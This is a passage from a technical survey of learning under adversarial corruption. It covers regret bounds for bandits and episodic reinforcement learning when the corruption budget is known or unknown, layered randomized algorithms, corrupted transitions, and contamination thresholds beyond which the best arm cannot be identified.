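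In a run of a million rounds, an algorithm with α = 1/2 has a clean regret of about 1,000, and about 1,000 units of corruption can ruin it. With α = 3/4, both numbers are about 31,600. The table compares the sum-type guarantees with the known-budget rate of √T + C, for two arms and ignoring constants. Regret cannot exceed a million for any algorithm.

| Budget C | Known budget, √T + C | Unknown budget, √T + C² | Unknown budget, T^(3/4) + C^(4/3) |
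|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 32,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 41,600 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000 | 247,000 |
| 31,600 | 32,600 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The guarantee with α = 3/4 is about 30 times worse than the other at the smallest budget, but it is better once the budget exceeds about 180. The known-budget rate is at least as good as both in every row.

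These results restrict the formula a guarantee can have, and the restriction matters only at budgets near T^α. At smaller budgets, an algorithm can lose less than C².

### Guessing a budget

The simplest approach is to run a known-budget algorithm with a guess at the budget, as He and colleagues do with CW-OFUL. If the guess is C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄ for every actual budget up to C̄, and beyond that it can be of order T. A guess of √T covers any budget up to √T and keeps the regret at order d√T, which is the best possible on clean data. With 20 features and a million rounds, that guess is 1,000 and both terms are 20,000. A guess of 10,000 covers a budget ten times as large but raises the guaranteed regret to about 220,000, whether or not any data is corrupted.

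The elimination algorithm with widened intervals works the same way for two arms. With a guess of T^α, its regret is of order T^α, apart from logarithms, for all budgets up to T^α. For larger budgets its regret can reach T, but C^(1/α) is larger than T, so the regret never exceeds the order of T^α + C^(1/α). The same reasoning gives the product bound T^α·C^(1/α − 1). Each point on either frontier can therefore be reached with a single guess. Wang and colleagues noted only that their lower bounds don't exclude algorithms with α above 1/2.

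With two arms, an algorithm can withstand an amount of corruption about equal to the regret it is allowed on clean data.

### Where the C² term comes from

Wang and colleagues wanted performance to worsen gradually rather than suddenly when the guessed budget is too low. Their phased elimination algorithm makes each phase twice as long as the last and widens its confidence intervals to allow for an assumed budget. This budget starts at about √T and later halves with each phase. Ignoring constants, the assumed budget in a later phase is T/n, where n is the number of times the algorithm plays each arm in that phase.

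The best arm survives while the assumed budget, T/n, is larger than C. The assumed budget falls to C when n reaches T/C. An adversary that uses its whole budget in that phase can move an arm's average by C/n = C²/T, and can make the algorithm drop the best arm in favor of one that is worse by about that much. Over T rounds, this adds about C² to the regret. Later phases are longer, so the same budget moves the averages less.

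With a million rounds and a budget of 100, the protection ends after 10,000 plays per arm. The adversary can then shift an arm's average by 0.01, and the learner loses 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total.

For K arms, Wang and colleagues prove a regret of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms. Bogunovic and colleagues' phased elimination algorithm for linear bandits also has a C² term in its regret bound, and He and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only for budgets up to about √T/d.

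In the worst case, using phases is no better than guessing the budget. For two arms, a guess of 1,000 guarantees a regret of about 2,000 at any budget up to 1,000, while the phases' guarantee of √T + C² is already 11,000 at a budget of 100. Neither guarantee is useful above a budget of about 1,000.

Wang and colleagues also run about log₂ T copies of an algorithm that needs to know the budget, with budget guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use a second algorithm to choose among the copies. They report regret of order KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3), depending on which method the second algorithm uses to choose. Their lemma and theorem match these rates to the methods in opposite ways, so the derivation needs checking. However, running one copy with a single guess already gives the same dependence on C and T.

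### Layers that receive a share of the tampering

Against an action-blind adversary, a learner can avoid most of this penalty by randomizing. Lykouris and colleagues first show this with two copies of the elimination algorithm. The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals and runs in most rounds, while the slow copy runs with probability 1/C∞. The adversary must choose its changes before the learner draws a copy, so each change reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C∞, and the expected total reaching it is at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the slow copy receives no more than ln(1/δ) + 3 units of corruption while it is still comparing arms. For δ = 1%, that is 7.6 units, however large the budget.

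This version needs the budget to set the probability. To remove that requirement, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies, called layers, and draw layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). With a million rounds and a budget of 100, some of the layers look like this:

| Layer | Share of rounds | Rounds | Tampering received on average, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500,000 | 50 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 62,500 | 6.3 |
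| 7 | 1/128 | 7,800 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 980 | 0.1 |

Each layer keeps its own averages and widens its intervals enough to allow for tampering of order log T, which is about 14 here. Layer 1 may drop the best arm, but layer 7 almost certainly won't. When a layer drops an arm, every faster layer drops it too, so layer 7 eventually corrects the mistakes of layers 1 to 6. If a layer has no arms left, the algorithm plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one. Some layer is slow enough for whatever budget the adversary has, so the algorithm works without estimating the budget or identifying that layer.

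With a gap of 0.1, layer 7 needs on the order of log T/Δ², or about 1,400, plays of the worse arm before it drops that arm. Meanwhile the faster layers may play the worse arm about 128 times as often, or roughly 180,000 times, for a loss of 18,000. The regret bound therefore has a corruption term of order C∞/Δ, multiplied by logarithms and the number of arms, while the lower bound from the masking argument is only of order C∞.

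Gupta and colleagues removed the factor of 1/Δ with a later algorithm that also plays arms at random. As Wang and colleagues quote it, the regret is of order log² T/Δ for each inferior arm plus a term proportional to C∞. With the same numbers and two arms, that is about 1,900 + 100. If a bound on the average regret over runs is enough, Tsallis-INF improves log² T/Δ to log T/Δ. Known-budget algorithms have regret of the same order, so in that case not knowing the budget increases the regret by at most a constant factor.

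### Linear bandits without the budget

Elimination doesn't work when the available actions change every round, as the section on dimensions explained. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) replaces elimination with a set of plausible weight vectors for each layer. In each round the algorithm draws layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and plays the action that looks best under the most favorable weights in that layer's set. When a layer's set becomes empty because its data contradict the pooled data, the algorithm uses the set of the next slower layer.

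The regret is of order C∞²·d√T, so the average regret per round goes to zero only if the budget grows more slowly than T^(1/4). With 20 features and a million rounds, the bound exceeds a million once the budget passes 7.

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) introduces COBE, a method that converts algorithms that need to know the budget into algorithms that don't. Combined with a robust version of OFUL, COBE has regret of order d√T + dCʳ, up to logarithmic factors, where Cʳ is the square-root measure from the section on dimensions. In that section's example, 100 rewards in a million rounds are each changed by 1, so Cʳ is 10,000. With 20 features, the corruption term is then 200,000.

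He and colleagues note in a remark that COBE also works with CW-OFUL as its base, which reduces the regret to d√T + dC∞. They present this bound as a consequence of COBE's general theorem and don't prove it separately. In the example, the corruption term falls to 2,000, the same as for CW-OFUL with a known budget.

When the available actions come from a fixed distribution, Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2022), in *Contexts can be Cheap*, reduce the problem to one with fixed actions, where elimination works again. For each candidate weight vector θ, they take the action with the highest predicted reward under θ and average its features over that distribution. Following θ in every round has the same expected reward as playing this averaged action. Their regret is of order d√T + d^(3/2)·C∞ for an unknown budget.

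The paper's survey of earlier bounds for fixed actions directly compares the two adversaries. When the budget is unknown, the known rate is d√T + d^(3/2)·C∞ if the adversary can't observe the learner's actions, plus C² if it can. With 20 features and a budget of 500, d^(3/2)·C∞ is about 45,000 and C² is 250,000.

### Why the layers fail once the adversary sees the action

The algorithm is protected because the adversary must spread its budget over rounds without knowing which layer will run. But an adversary that sees the chosen arm can often infer the layer. Suppose B is the best arm and early tampering has made the fast layers drop it. Every later play of B then comes from a slower layer that is still testing it. The adversary lowers the reward only in those rounds, so its whole budget goes to layers that were supposed to receive almost none of it. In the example, layer 7 can receive close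 to 100 units instead of 0.8. It then drops B as well, which removes B from all the faster layers.

The layered algorithm has a clean regret of order log² T/Δ, so by the theorem from the previous section, an attack budget of that order is enough. For a gap of Δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about 1,900 units for a million rounds and 4,300 for a billion.

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the algorithms designed for unknown action-blind budgets carry over, because all rely on random play. Their own algorithms for unknown budgets instead use wide intervals, which slow learning in every round.

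### What remains when the guarantee must hold in nearly every run

Even against an action-blind adversary, the high-probability guarantees above have a clean-data term of log² T, compared with log T for an algorithm that knows the budget. A result on pricing suggests that the extra log T factor may be more than a weakness of the proofs.

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies a seller who posts a price to each buyer and observes only whether the buyer accepts. A buyer accepts any price up to their valuation, which is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. If the valuation is v, a sale at price p adds v − p to the regret, and a lost sale adds v. The adversary can falsify the sale report in up to C rounds.

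When the seller knows C, the regret is of order Cd + d² log T. The algorithm keeps enough separate sets of past observations that false reports can spoil only a minority of them, then posts the median of the sets' low estimates.

Without C, the algorithm can't decide how many sets to keep, so it uses one and tests it. In a small, random share of rounds, it posts a price slightly above its estimate. A sale at that price proves the estimate is too low, and the algorithm starts a new set. The adversary must decide which rounds to attack before the seller draws the price, so it can't save its budget for the few test rounds.

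Not knowing C adds a term of order d log² T to the regret, for a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T. With one feature (d = 1), a million rounds (T = 10⁶) and 100 false reports (C = 100), the regret is about 114 if the seller knows C and about 305 otherwise, ignoring constants.

Castiglioni and Stradi prove that at this confidence level the log² T term is necessary, even if all buyers have the same valuation and the adversary picks its rounds in advance. They show that no seller without C can guarantee regret of aC + b log² T for every C, where a is any constant and b is a small constant that depends on a. For a = 1, the proof goes as follows:

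1. **First world.** Every buyer's valuation is 1/2 and nobody tampers. Each price above 1/2 loses a sale worth 1/2, so the seller can post at most 2b log² T such prices, except in a share 1/T of runs.
2. **A quiet interval.** Consider intervals that run from round s + 1 to round 9s, each starting where the last one ended. The number of intervals is of order log T, so in at least one of them the seller posts only a small multiple of log T high prices, with probability close to 1/2 or more.
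3. **Second world.** Every buyer's valuation is 1. The adversary attacks the first s rounds and another s rounds chosen at random from the 8s in the quiet interval. In those rounds it reports a sale only if the price is at most 1/2. Its budget is 2s.
4. **A lucky attack.** Prices up to 1/2 produce a sale in both worlds, so only the high prices can reveal the difference. If all the high prices in the interval happen to fall in attacked rounds, the seller observes the same reports as in the first world and posts the same prices. Since there are so few of them, this happens with probability at least 1/√T.
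5. **The loss.** The seller then posts low prices in at least 7.5s rounds of the interval and loses at least 1/2 in each, or 3.75s in total. The guarantee allows 2s + b log² T, which is at most 3s.

Steps 2 and 4 occur together with probability about 1/(2√T), or one run in 2,000 for a million rounds. The assumed guarantee allows only one failure in a million runs, so it can't hold.

The proof depends on this strict standard. The attack breaks the guarantee in only one run in 2,000, so a seller who accepts failure in 1% of runs could still meet it. The theorem doesn't show whether regret of order C + log T is possible at that failure rate. The constants are also small. For a = 1, b is about 0.005, so b log² T is less than 1 for a million rounds, and the proof applies only when T is large enough.

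## Sequential decisions: corrupted rewards and corrupted transitions

In a bandit, an action affects only the current round's reward, but in many tasks it also affects which choices the learner faces next. Reinforcement learning theorists model such tasks as an episodic Markov decision process, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. At each step, the learner sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The next state is drawn from a transition distribution that depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the step.

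A policy picks an action for each state and step, and its value is its expected total reward per episode. The regret over T episodes is T times the value of the best policy minus the sum of the values of the policies the learner used. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

The adversary can now alter the next state as well as the reward. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), cites this as the reason the problem is harder than a corrupted bandit. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) gives the example of a chatbot talking with a hostile user, who controls both the rewards and the transitions throughout the conversation.

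### One altered move

Suppose a warehouse robot moves between four places: Dock, Corridor, Shelf and Dead End. Each episode has ten steps and starts at Dock. Going left from Dock leads to Corridor, and going left from Corridor leads to Shelf. Going right from Dock or Corridor leads to Dead End. The robot can't leave Shelf or Dead End. Each step at Shelf gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0, so the best policy goes left twice and collects a total reward of 8.

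Whenever the robot goes left from Dock, the adversary sends it to Dead End instead. Both actions at Dock now look worthless, although the adversary hasn't changed any rewards. The robot also gets no data about Corridor, so when the tampering stops, it still has to learn which way to go from there.

If the adversary can alter 100 moves, it can do this for at least 100 episodes. The robot can't distinguish this warehouse from one in which left and right at Dock are swapped, so by the masking argument it goes the wrong way in at least 50 of those episodes in one of the two warehouses. Each mistake loses 8 units of reward, for a total loss of at least 400. To make Shelf look worthless by altering rewards instead, the adversary would have to erase eight rewards per episode, so 100 units of corruption would last only 12 episodes.

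### Measures of transition corruption

Papers measure transition corruption in at least four ways:

| Measure | What one unit of budget pays for |
|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes | Any changes within one episode |
| Corrupted steps | Any change to the reward and next state at one step |
| Total variation | Moving a total probability of 1 from some next states to others at one step |
| Density ratio | Doubling the probability of any next state at one step |

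With a budget of C episodes, an adversary can corrupt up to HC steps, where H is the number of steps per episode. As with rewards, an action-observing adversary's budget counts only changes at the states and actions the learner reaches, while an action-blind adversary's budget counts the largest change at any state and action.

*On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also considers an adversary that falsifies what the learner observes without changing the true state, as when someone tampers with a robot's camera images. The learner then picks an action suited to the wrong state, and its regret is calculated from the rewards it actually earns.

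### Every state-action pair has to be checked

In a bandit with K arms, an adversary that observes the learner's actions can force a loss of order KC. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order SA·C for decision processes, even when the learner knows C. Zhang (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and Applications to Block MDP*, states the condition that the number of episodes is at least 2SA·C.

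For one state, Wu and colleagues argue, as in the twenty-arm example, that an arm the learner has played fewer than C times could still be the best.

Arranging the states in a tree turns them into many arms. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses such a tree in a proof about logged data, and a tree also works here. Suppose there are four actions and 15 states, arranged in levels of 1, 2, 4 and 8. In the upper levels, two actions lead down to the next level and the other two leave the learner where it is. Each episode has four steps, so a learner that goes straight down has one action left when it reaches the bottom. The bottom level has 8 × 4 = 32 state-action pairs. One of them has reward 1 and the others have reward 0.

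Each episode is now one play of a 32-armed bandit, so the twenty-arm argument applies. If the adversary can corrupt 100 episodes and the winning arm is drawn at random, then with probability at least 1/2 the learner has lost at least 1,501 units of reward after 1,600 episodes. The bound holds even if the learner knows the whole tree in advance, except for the location of the reward.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CR-MVP, has regret of order

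√(SAT) + S²A + SA·C

up to logarithms, when it knows C. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting moves, then plans as if each state-action pair were somewhat better than the data suggest. Ordinary algorithms of this kind add a bonus for noise. Tampering in C steps can change any count by at most C, so after n visits to a pair, CR-MVP adds a further bonus of 2·min{2C/|n − C|, 1}. This stays at its maximum of 2 until n reaches 3C and then shrinks roughly in proportion to C/n. Summed over all visits, it comes to order C log T per pair, and there are SA pairs.

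With ten states, five actions, a million episodes and C = 100, the three terms are about 7,100, 500 and 5,000.

### How the length of an episode enters

H appears in this guarantee only through logarithms, because Wu and colleagues assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. An episode must be long enough to reach the bottom of the tree, but this takes only a few steps because the number of states grows exponentially with depth.

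If each step gives a reward of up to 1, an episode of H steps can give a total reward of H, and the adversary can hide the entrance to the rewarding part of the process by altering one transition. The bound for corrupted transitions then grows to order H·SA·C. The extra factor of H doesn't apply when the budget measures the total change in reward, because the adversary has to erase every reward it wants to hide, as in the warehouse example.

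Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, get a factor of H even though the total reward is at most 1. Their lower bound is

(H − 2)(d − 1)C/64

for d actions, where C is a separate budget for each step of the episode. It holds when the learner knows C and the number of episodes is at least of order dCH + H². The construction has four states:

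1. The learner starts in a waiting state. At each step it stays there with probability 1 − 1/H and otherwise moves to a decision state.
2. In the decision state, one of the d actions leads to the goal with probability 3/4, and each of the others with probability 1/4. The best action can differ from step to step.
3. A learner that misses the goal lands in a losing state. The goal pays 1 at the end of the episode, so each wrong action costs 1/2 on average.

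The adversary corrupts the transitions out of the decision state. When the learner plays the best action, the adversary can reduce the chance of reaching the goal to 1/4, the same as for the other actions. This triples the probability of the losing state, which uses 2 units of budget as measured by the density ratio, so a budget of C can hide the best action for C/2 plays. The decision at each step is in effect a separate bandit with d arms, and the learner needs on the order of dC/2 plays to find its best arm. Up to H − 2 such bandits run in parallel, each with its own budget.

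The factor of H therefore comes from an adversary whose total budget is about HC. For ten steps, five actions and a budget of 100 per step, the theorem guarantees a loss of at least 50, while the corruption term in Ye and colleagues' matching upper bound, of order HdC, is 5,000 before constants.

The upper bound comes from a model-based learner, which estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to choose its policy. The algorithm fits a model by maximum likelihood and gives less weight to observations from unfamiliar states and actions, as CW-OFUL does for linear bandits.

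The weights use total variation but the budget uses the density ratio, and the two can differ greatly. Raising the chance of a rare next state from 1% to 10% at the expense of a common one is a change of 0.09 in total variation but 9 in density ratio. The density ratio is at least twice the total variation, so the lower bound also holds for a total-variation budget, up to a constant. The upper bound doesn't transfer in the same way. It also assumes that the adversary never sends the learner to a next state that would be impossible without corruption, which rules out the attack on the warehouse robot.

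### From multiplying the regret to adding to it

The earliest guarantee for corrupted transitions was much weaker than the lower bound. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun treat an adversary that corrupts whole episodes and a learner that doesn't know how many. Zhang gives their regret as being of order

C√(SAHT) + C·S²A + C²·SA

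Here C multiplies the clean-data term, so the guarantee is useless once C reaches about √T. With the figures used for CR-MVP and ten steps per episode, the first term alone is about 2.2 million, but a learner can lose at most 1 million over a million episodes where each episode's total reward is at most 1.

Chen and colleagues proved a regret bound in which the corruption is an added term instead of a multiplier. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, estimates the value of each and removes those that look clearly worse. It requires an exploration procedure that they describe as computationally inefficient.

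Wei, Dann and Zimmert, in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then reached

min{1/Δ, √T} + C

without knowing C, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on S, A and H. Here Δ is the difference in value between the best policy and the second-best. They describe it as the first worst-case optimal bound for a learner that isn't told the budget. For linear processes, in which features describe the rewards and transitions, they give an efficient algorithm with regret of order √((1 + C)T) and an inefficient one with √T + C. For a million episodes and C = 100, these are about 10,000 and 1,100.

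The guarantee depends on their adversary being action-blind. Against an action-observing adversary, an algorithm with clean regret of order √T can't keep its corruption term at order C (see the section on unknown budgets). Wu and colleagues also prove this, by ruling out any term T^α·C^β with α + β/2 below 1. The proof uses only a bandit, so it applies to every decision process that contains one.

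Wu and colleagues also apply their result to unintentional errors. Suppose software infers a robot's state from camera images and is wrong with probability ε. Over T episodes, it misreads about εHT states, which has the same effect as an adversary corrupting that many steps. Learning to read the images this accurately takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. If ε is about 1/√T, the number of misread states and the number of learning steps are both of order √T.

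The constants matter here too. With ten states, five actions, ten steps and a million episodes, ε is 0.001 and the robot misreads about 10,000 states. The corruption term is then 500,000, half the maximum possible loss.

If the adversary instead controls a fixed fraction ε of the episodes, its corruption budget grows with T, and suboptimality of at least order Hε remains no matter how large T is. The next section covers this case.

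### Unlimited changes to the rewards or to the transitions

If the corruption is unlimited, no learner can do well on the true rewards. The section on altered rewards described a fairer comparison, in which the learner is scored on the altered rewards against the best fixed policy for them. Under this comparison, Exp3 has regret of order √T for bandits whatever the adversary does.

This extends to decision processes if the adversary can change only the rewards. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a guarantee of order √(H³S²AT) for a learner that doesn't know the fixed transitions and sees only the rewards it receives.

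If the adversary can also choose new transitions in every episode, the regret can grow exponentially with H. Tian and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(2^H·T) for two states and two actions, and *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), by Liu, Wang and Jin, also proved exponential hardness. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, extended the bound to

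√(A^H·ST)

and gave an algorithm that matches it up to logarithms.

A combination lock shows where the exponential comes from. There are two states, X and Y, and two actions, and the adversary fixes a secret sequence of H actions. In every episode, it tosses a coin for each step after the first to decide whether X or Y means "on track" at that step. From the on-track state, the secret action leads to the next on-track state, and the other action takes the learner off track until the episode ends. The learner receives a reward of 1 with probability slightly above 1/2 if it completes the whole sequence, and with probability exactly 1/2 otherwise.

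The learner sees a random string of X's and Y's whatever actions it takes, so it cannot use the states to judge whether those actions are right. It can only try a full action sequence and observe the reward at the end, which gives no information about the other sequences. The problem is therefore a bandit with 2^H arms, or about a million when H = 20, and the clean benchmark is √(2^H·T).

When the transitions are fixed, by contrast, the learner can work out where its actions lead. Each reward it sees then applies to every policy that passes through the same state, action and step. In a process with two states, two actions and 20 steps, there are only 80 combinations of state, action and step.

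The next table shows the number of episodes needed for the average loss per episode to fall to a tenth of the maximum, for two states and two actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The loss at each step is at most 1.

| Steps per episode | Adversary changes only rewards: enough | Adversary also changes transitions: needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16,000 | 520,000 |
| 30 | 24,000 | 240 million |
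| 40 | 32,000 | 140 billion |

### What the learner gets to see

Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the exponential lower bound arises because the learner does not see the transitions the adversary chose. They compare learners that see all of the adversary's choices after each episode with learners that see only what happened along their own path.

| Transitions seen | Rewards seen | Every algorithm can lose at least | Best guarantee |
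|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | √(H³ST log A) | √(H³ST log A) |
| All | Own path | √(H³SAT) | √(H³S²AT log A) |
| Own path | All | √(A^(H−1)·ST) | √(A^H·ST) |
| Own path | Own path | √(A^H·ST) | √(A^H·ST) |

In the lock, a learner that sees all the transitions after each episode can tell which state was on track and which action led to the next on-track state. Seeing all the rewards instead removes only one step from the exponent, because the learner still has to get through the rest of the sequence.

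The polynomial rates in the top two rows measure how much data the learner needs, not how much computing time. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved in 2013 that achieving regret sublinear in T is computationally hard even with full information. The algorithms that reach these rates search over all deterministic policies, of which there are A^(HS) if the action can depend on the step.

### Between a small budget and no limit

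According to Schlisselberg and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Jin and colleagues achieves regret of order √T + Cᴾ, where Cᴾ is the total variation of the transition corruption and regret is measured against the best policy for the corrupted process. The bound has no term for reward corruption, however much the rewards change. If regret is measured on the true process instead, reward corruption adds a linear term.

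The lock shows why the bound must include Cᴾ to the first power. Total variation is at most 1 per step, so Cᴾ is at most HT even when the adversary controls every transition. Suppose some algorithm guaranteed a bound of poly(H, S, A)·(√T + (Cᴾ)^0.9). If T is about S·A^H, which is exponentially large in H, this bound would be far smaller than T for long episodes. But the lower bound for that many episodes is of order T, so no algorithm can achieve this guarantee.

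A corruption budget is a poor description of an environment with one permanently vulnerable point, such as a network with a single compromised router. The adversary changes one step in every episode, so Cᴾ is of order T and a guarantee of √T + Cᴾ is vacuous because it grows linearly in T. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose the transitions freely at Λ steps and keep them fixed at the others. The lower bound becomes √(A^(Λ+1)·ST). With two actions, 20 steps and one vulnerable step, the exponential factor under the square root falls from about a million to 4.

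Their main algorithm keeps track of what happened at the vulnerable steps and estimates the rest of the process separately for each possible outcome. Its regret is of order

H·S^Λ·√(SA^(Λ+1)·T) + √(H⁴S²AT)

plus a term that doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms. The factor S^Λ isn't in the lower bound. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive, another algorithm replaces it with S, but it is computationally inefficient.

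Both algorithms need to know which steps are vulnerable. When the steps are unknown, Schlisselberg and colleagues run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of Λ steps and use Exp3 to choose among the copies, which adds a term of order T^(2/3). They expect that a better method could avoid this term, because the term comes from how they combine the copies.

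## Contamination fractions beyond which the best arm cannot be identified

An adversary that controls a constant share ε of the data, instead of a fixed budget, causes a loss that more data cannot remove. If bots produce a share ε of a website's traffic and two ads have similar enough click rates, it is impossible to tell which ad is better, however much traffic the site gets.

The usual model of this situation comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964. Suppose an arm's true rewards follow a distribution P. Each time the learner plays the arm, it observes a true reward with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, it observes a reward from another distribution Q, which the adversary chooses. The observed rewards therefore follow the mixture

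(1 − ε)P + εQ

The learner may know ε, but it doesn't know Q or which rewards are false.

### When the adversary can make two arms look identical

The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The adversary can choose Q₀ and Q₁ so that two arms with true distributions P₀ and P₁ produce the same mixture exactly when

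TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ ε/(1 − ε)

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose the two mixtures are equal. Rearranging gives (1 − ε)(P₀ − P₁) = ε(Q₁ − Q₀). The probabilities of any event under Q₀ and Q₁ differ by at most 1, so its probabilities under P₀ and P₁ differ by at most ε/(1 − ε).

To see that the condition is sufficient, let M be the larger of P₀ and P₁ at each outcome. Then M has total mass 1 + TV(P₀, P₁).

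1. The adversary adds (1 − ε)(M − P₀) to the first arm's mixture and (1 − ε)(M − P₁) to the second's.
2. Each addition has a total probability of (1 − ε)·TV(P₀, P₁), which is at most ε, so the adversary can afford it.
3. If part of its share ε remains, the adversary uses it in the same way on both arms, for example by reporting rewards of 0.

Both arms then follow (1 − ε)M plus the same remainder.

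For example, suppose the rewards are 0 or 1, the better arm gives a 1 with probability 0.55, the other with probability 0.5, and ε is 5%. The adversary makes all of the better arm's false rewards 0, so the learner observes a 1 in 0.95 × 0.55 = 52.25% of that arm's plays. The adversary makes 95% of the other arm's false rewards 1, so the learner observes a 1 in 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 52.25% of its plays too.

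### How large a gap the adversary can hide

For rewards of 0 or 1, the total variation distance between two arms is the gap Δ. The adversary can therefore hide any gap up to ε/(1 − ε), which is about 0.053 when ε is 5%. In the advertising example, where the click rates are 5% and 3%, it needs to corrupt slightly less than 2% of each ad's displays.

A learner can detect any larger gap by comparing the arms' averages. With enough plays, the better arm averages at least (1 − ε)μ, where μ is its true mean, and the other arm averages at most (1 − ε)(μ − Δ) + ε. The better arm's average is higher whenever Δ exceeds ε/(1 − ε), so the threshold is exact. The same argument works for any rewards between 0 and 1.

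If the rewards have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This distance equals 0.053 when the gap Δ is about 0.13σ.

| Share of false rewards ε | Largest hidden gap, 0/1 rewards | Largest hidden gap, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.025σ |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.13σ |
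| 10% | 0.11 | 0.28σ |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.64σ |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.9σ |
| 50% | every gap | every gap |

More plays reduce the error from ordinary noise but not the error from contamination. With 20,000 plays of each arm in the example above, chance moves the difference between the two averages by about 0.005, a tenth of the gap, and four times as many plays would halve this. Contamination makes both averages converge to 52.25%, so the learner can't tell the arms apart without something beyond these data, such as a sample it knows to be clean, which a later section covers.

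At ε = 1/2, the threshold ε/(1 − ε) reaches 1, the largest value that total variation can take. The adversary can then draw each arm's false rewards from the other arm's true distribution, so both arms become an even mixture of P₀ and P₁, for any P₀ and P₁. Every method therefore breaks down at 1/2, which corresponds to what statisticians call the breakdown point, the contamination fraction at which an estimate can become arbitrarily bad. At ε = 0.49, a learner can still distinguish an arm whose true reward is always 1 from one whose true reward is always 0, because the first shows a 1 in at least 51% of plays and the second in at most 49%.

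### The loss per round

If the gap equals the threshold, the adversary can mask it for the whole run. In one of the two possible worlds, the learner then loses at least half the gap, or

ε/(2(1 − ε))

per round on average. With ε at 5%, this is 0.026 per round, or about 26,300 over a million rounds and 263,000 over ten million. The clean benchmark √(KT) grows only from 1,410 to 4,470. The earlier bound of C/2, with C = εT, gives nearly the same loss, 25,000 over a million rounds.

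Adding arms raises this floor only slightly. With twenty arms it is 0.050 per round, and it can never exceed the gap of 0.053. This assumes that ε is the share of false rewards on each arm. If the adversary can instead corrupt 5% of all rounds and sees the learner's choices, it can corrupt only one arm. A learner that plays twenty arms equally often would then see no true rewards from the best one. The next section describes a similar concentration in logged data.

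The floor applies only to gaps at or below the threshold. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, study regret on the true rewards when false rewards arrive at random and can have any size. For a pair of 0/1 arms, they find the same threshold, expressed in terms of the standard deviation. For gaps above the threshold, their lower bounds grow only as log T.

Two arms with true means of 0.6 and 0.4 are far enough apart to distinguish at ε = 5%. The adversary can lower the better arm's observed mean to 0.57 and raise the other's to 0.43, but it can't make them equal. An algorithm that performs well on all such problems must play the worse arm about 25 log T times, compared with 12 log T on clean data. Over a million rounds, its loss rises from about 34 to 70. If the gap were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same contamination could force a loss of 25,000.

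### When the adversary sees the reward first

In Huber's model, false rewards arrive at random times. An adversary that sees the true reward is more powerful because it can replace only the rewards that would reveal the better arm. It can change an arm's reward distribution P into any distribution within a total variation distance of ε. It can therefore make two arms look identical exactly when TV(P₀, P₁) is at most 2ε, by moving both distributions to their midpoint.

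At ε = 5%, the largest gap the adversary can hide rises from 0.053 to 0.1 with 0/1 rewards, and from 0.13σ to 0.25σ with Gaussian noise. For example, if two arms with 0/1 rewards have means of 0.55 and 0.45, the adversary can change a 1 to a 0 in 5% of the better arm's plays and a 0 to a 1 in 5% of the other's, so that both arms return 1 half the time. The breakdown point is still 1/2.

*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* studies a learner that has T rounds to find the best arm, against an adversary that sees every arm's reward but not the learner's choice. Let C∞/T be the average corruption per round and Δ the gap between the mean rewards of the best two arms. The paper proves that when C∞/T exceeds 2Δ, every algorithm names the wrong arm with probability close to 1/2 or more on some problem, even if T is very large. The paper's algorithm succeeds with high probability when C∞/T is below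 Δ/(8M), where M is the number of phases in which it eliminates arms. With two arms and Δ = 0.1, the lower bound applies above 0.2 and the algorithm's guarantee holds below 0.0125.

The paper leaves the difference between these bounds open, but two short arguments show that for 0/1 rewards the threshold is Δ/2, or 0.05 in this example:

- **Below Δ/2, the learner can succeed.** It picks an arm uniformly at random in every round. The adversary has to choose its changes before the draw, so it can shift each arm's average by at most about C∞/T. Two averages can move toward each other by at most twice that, which is less than Δ.
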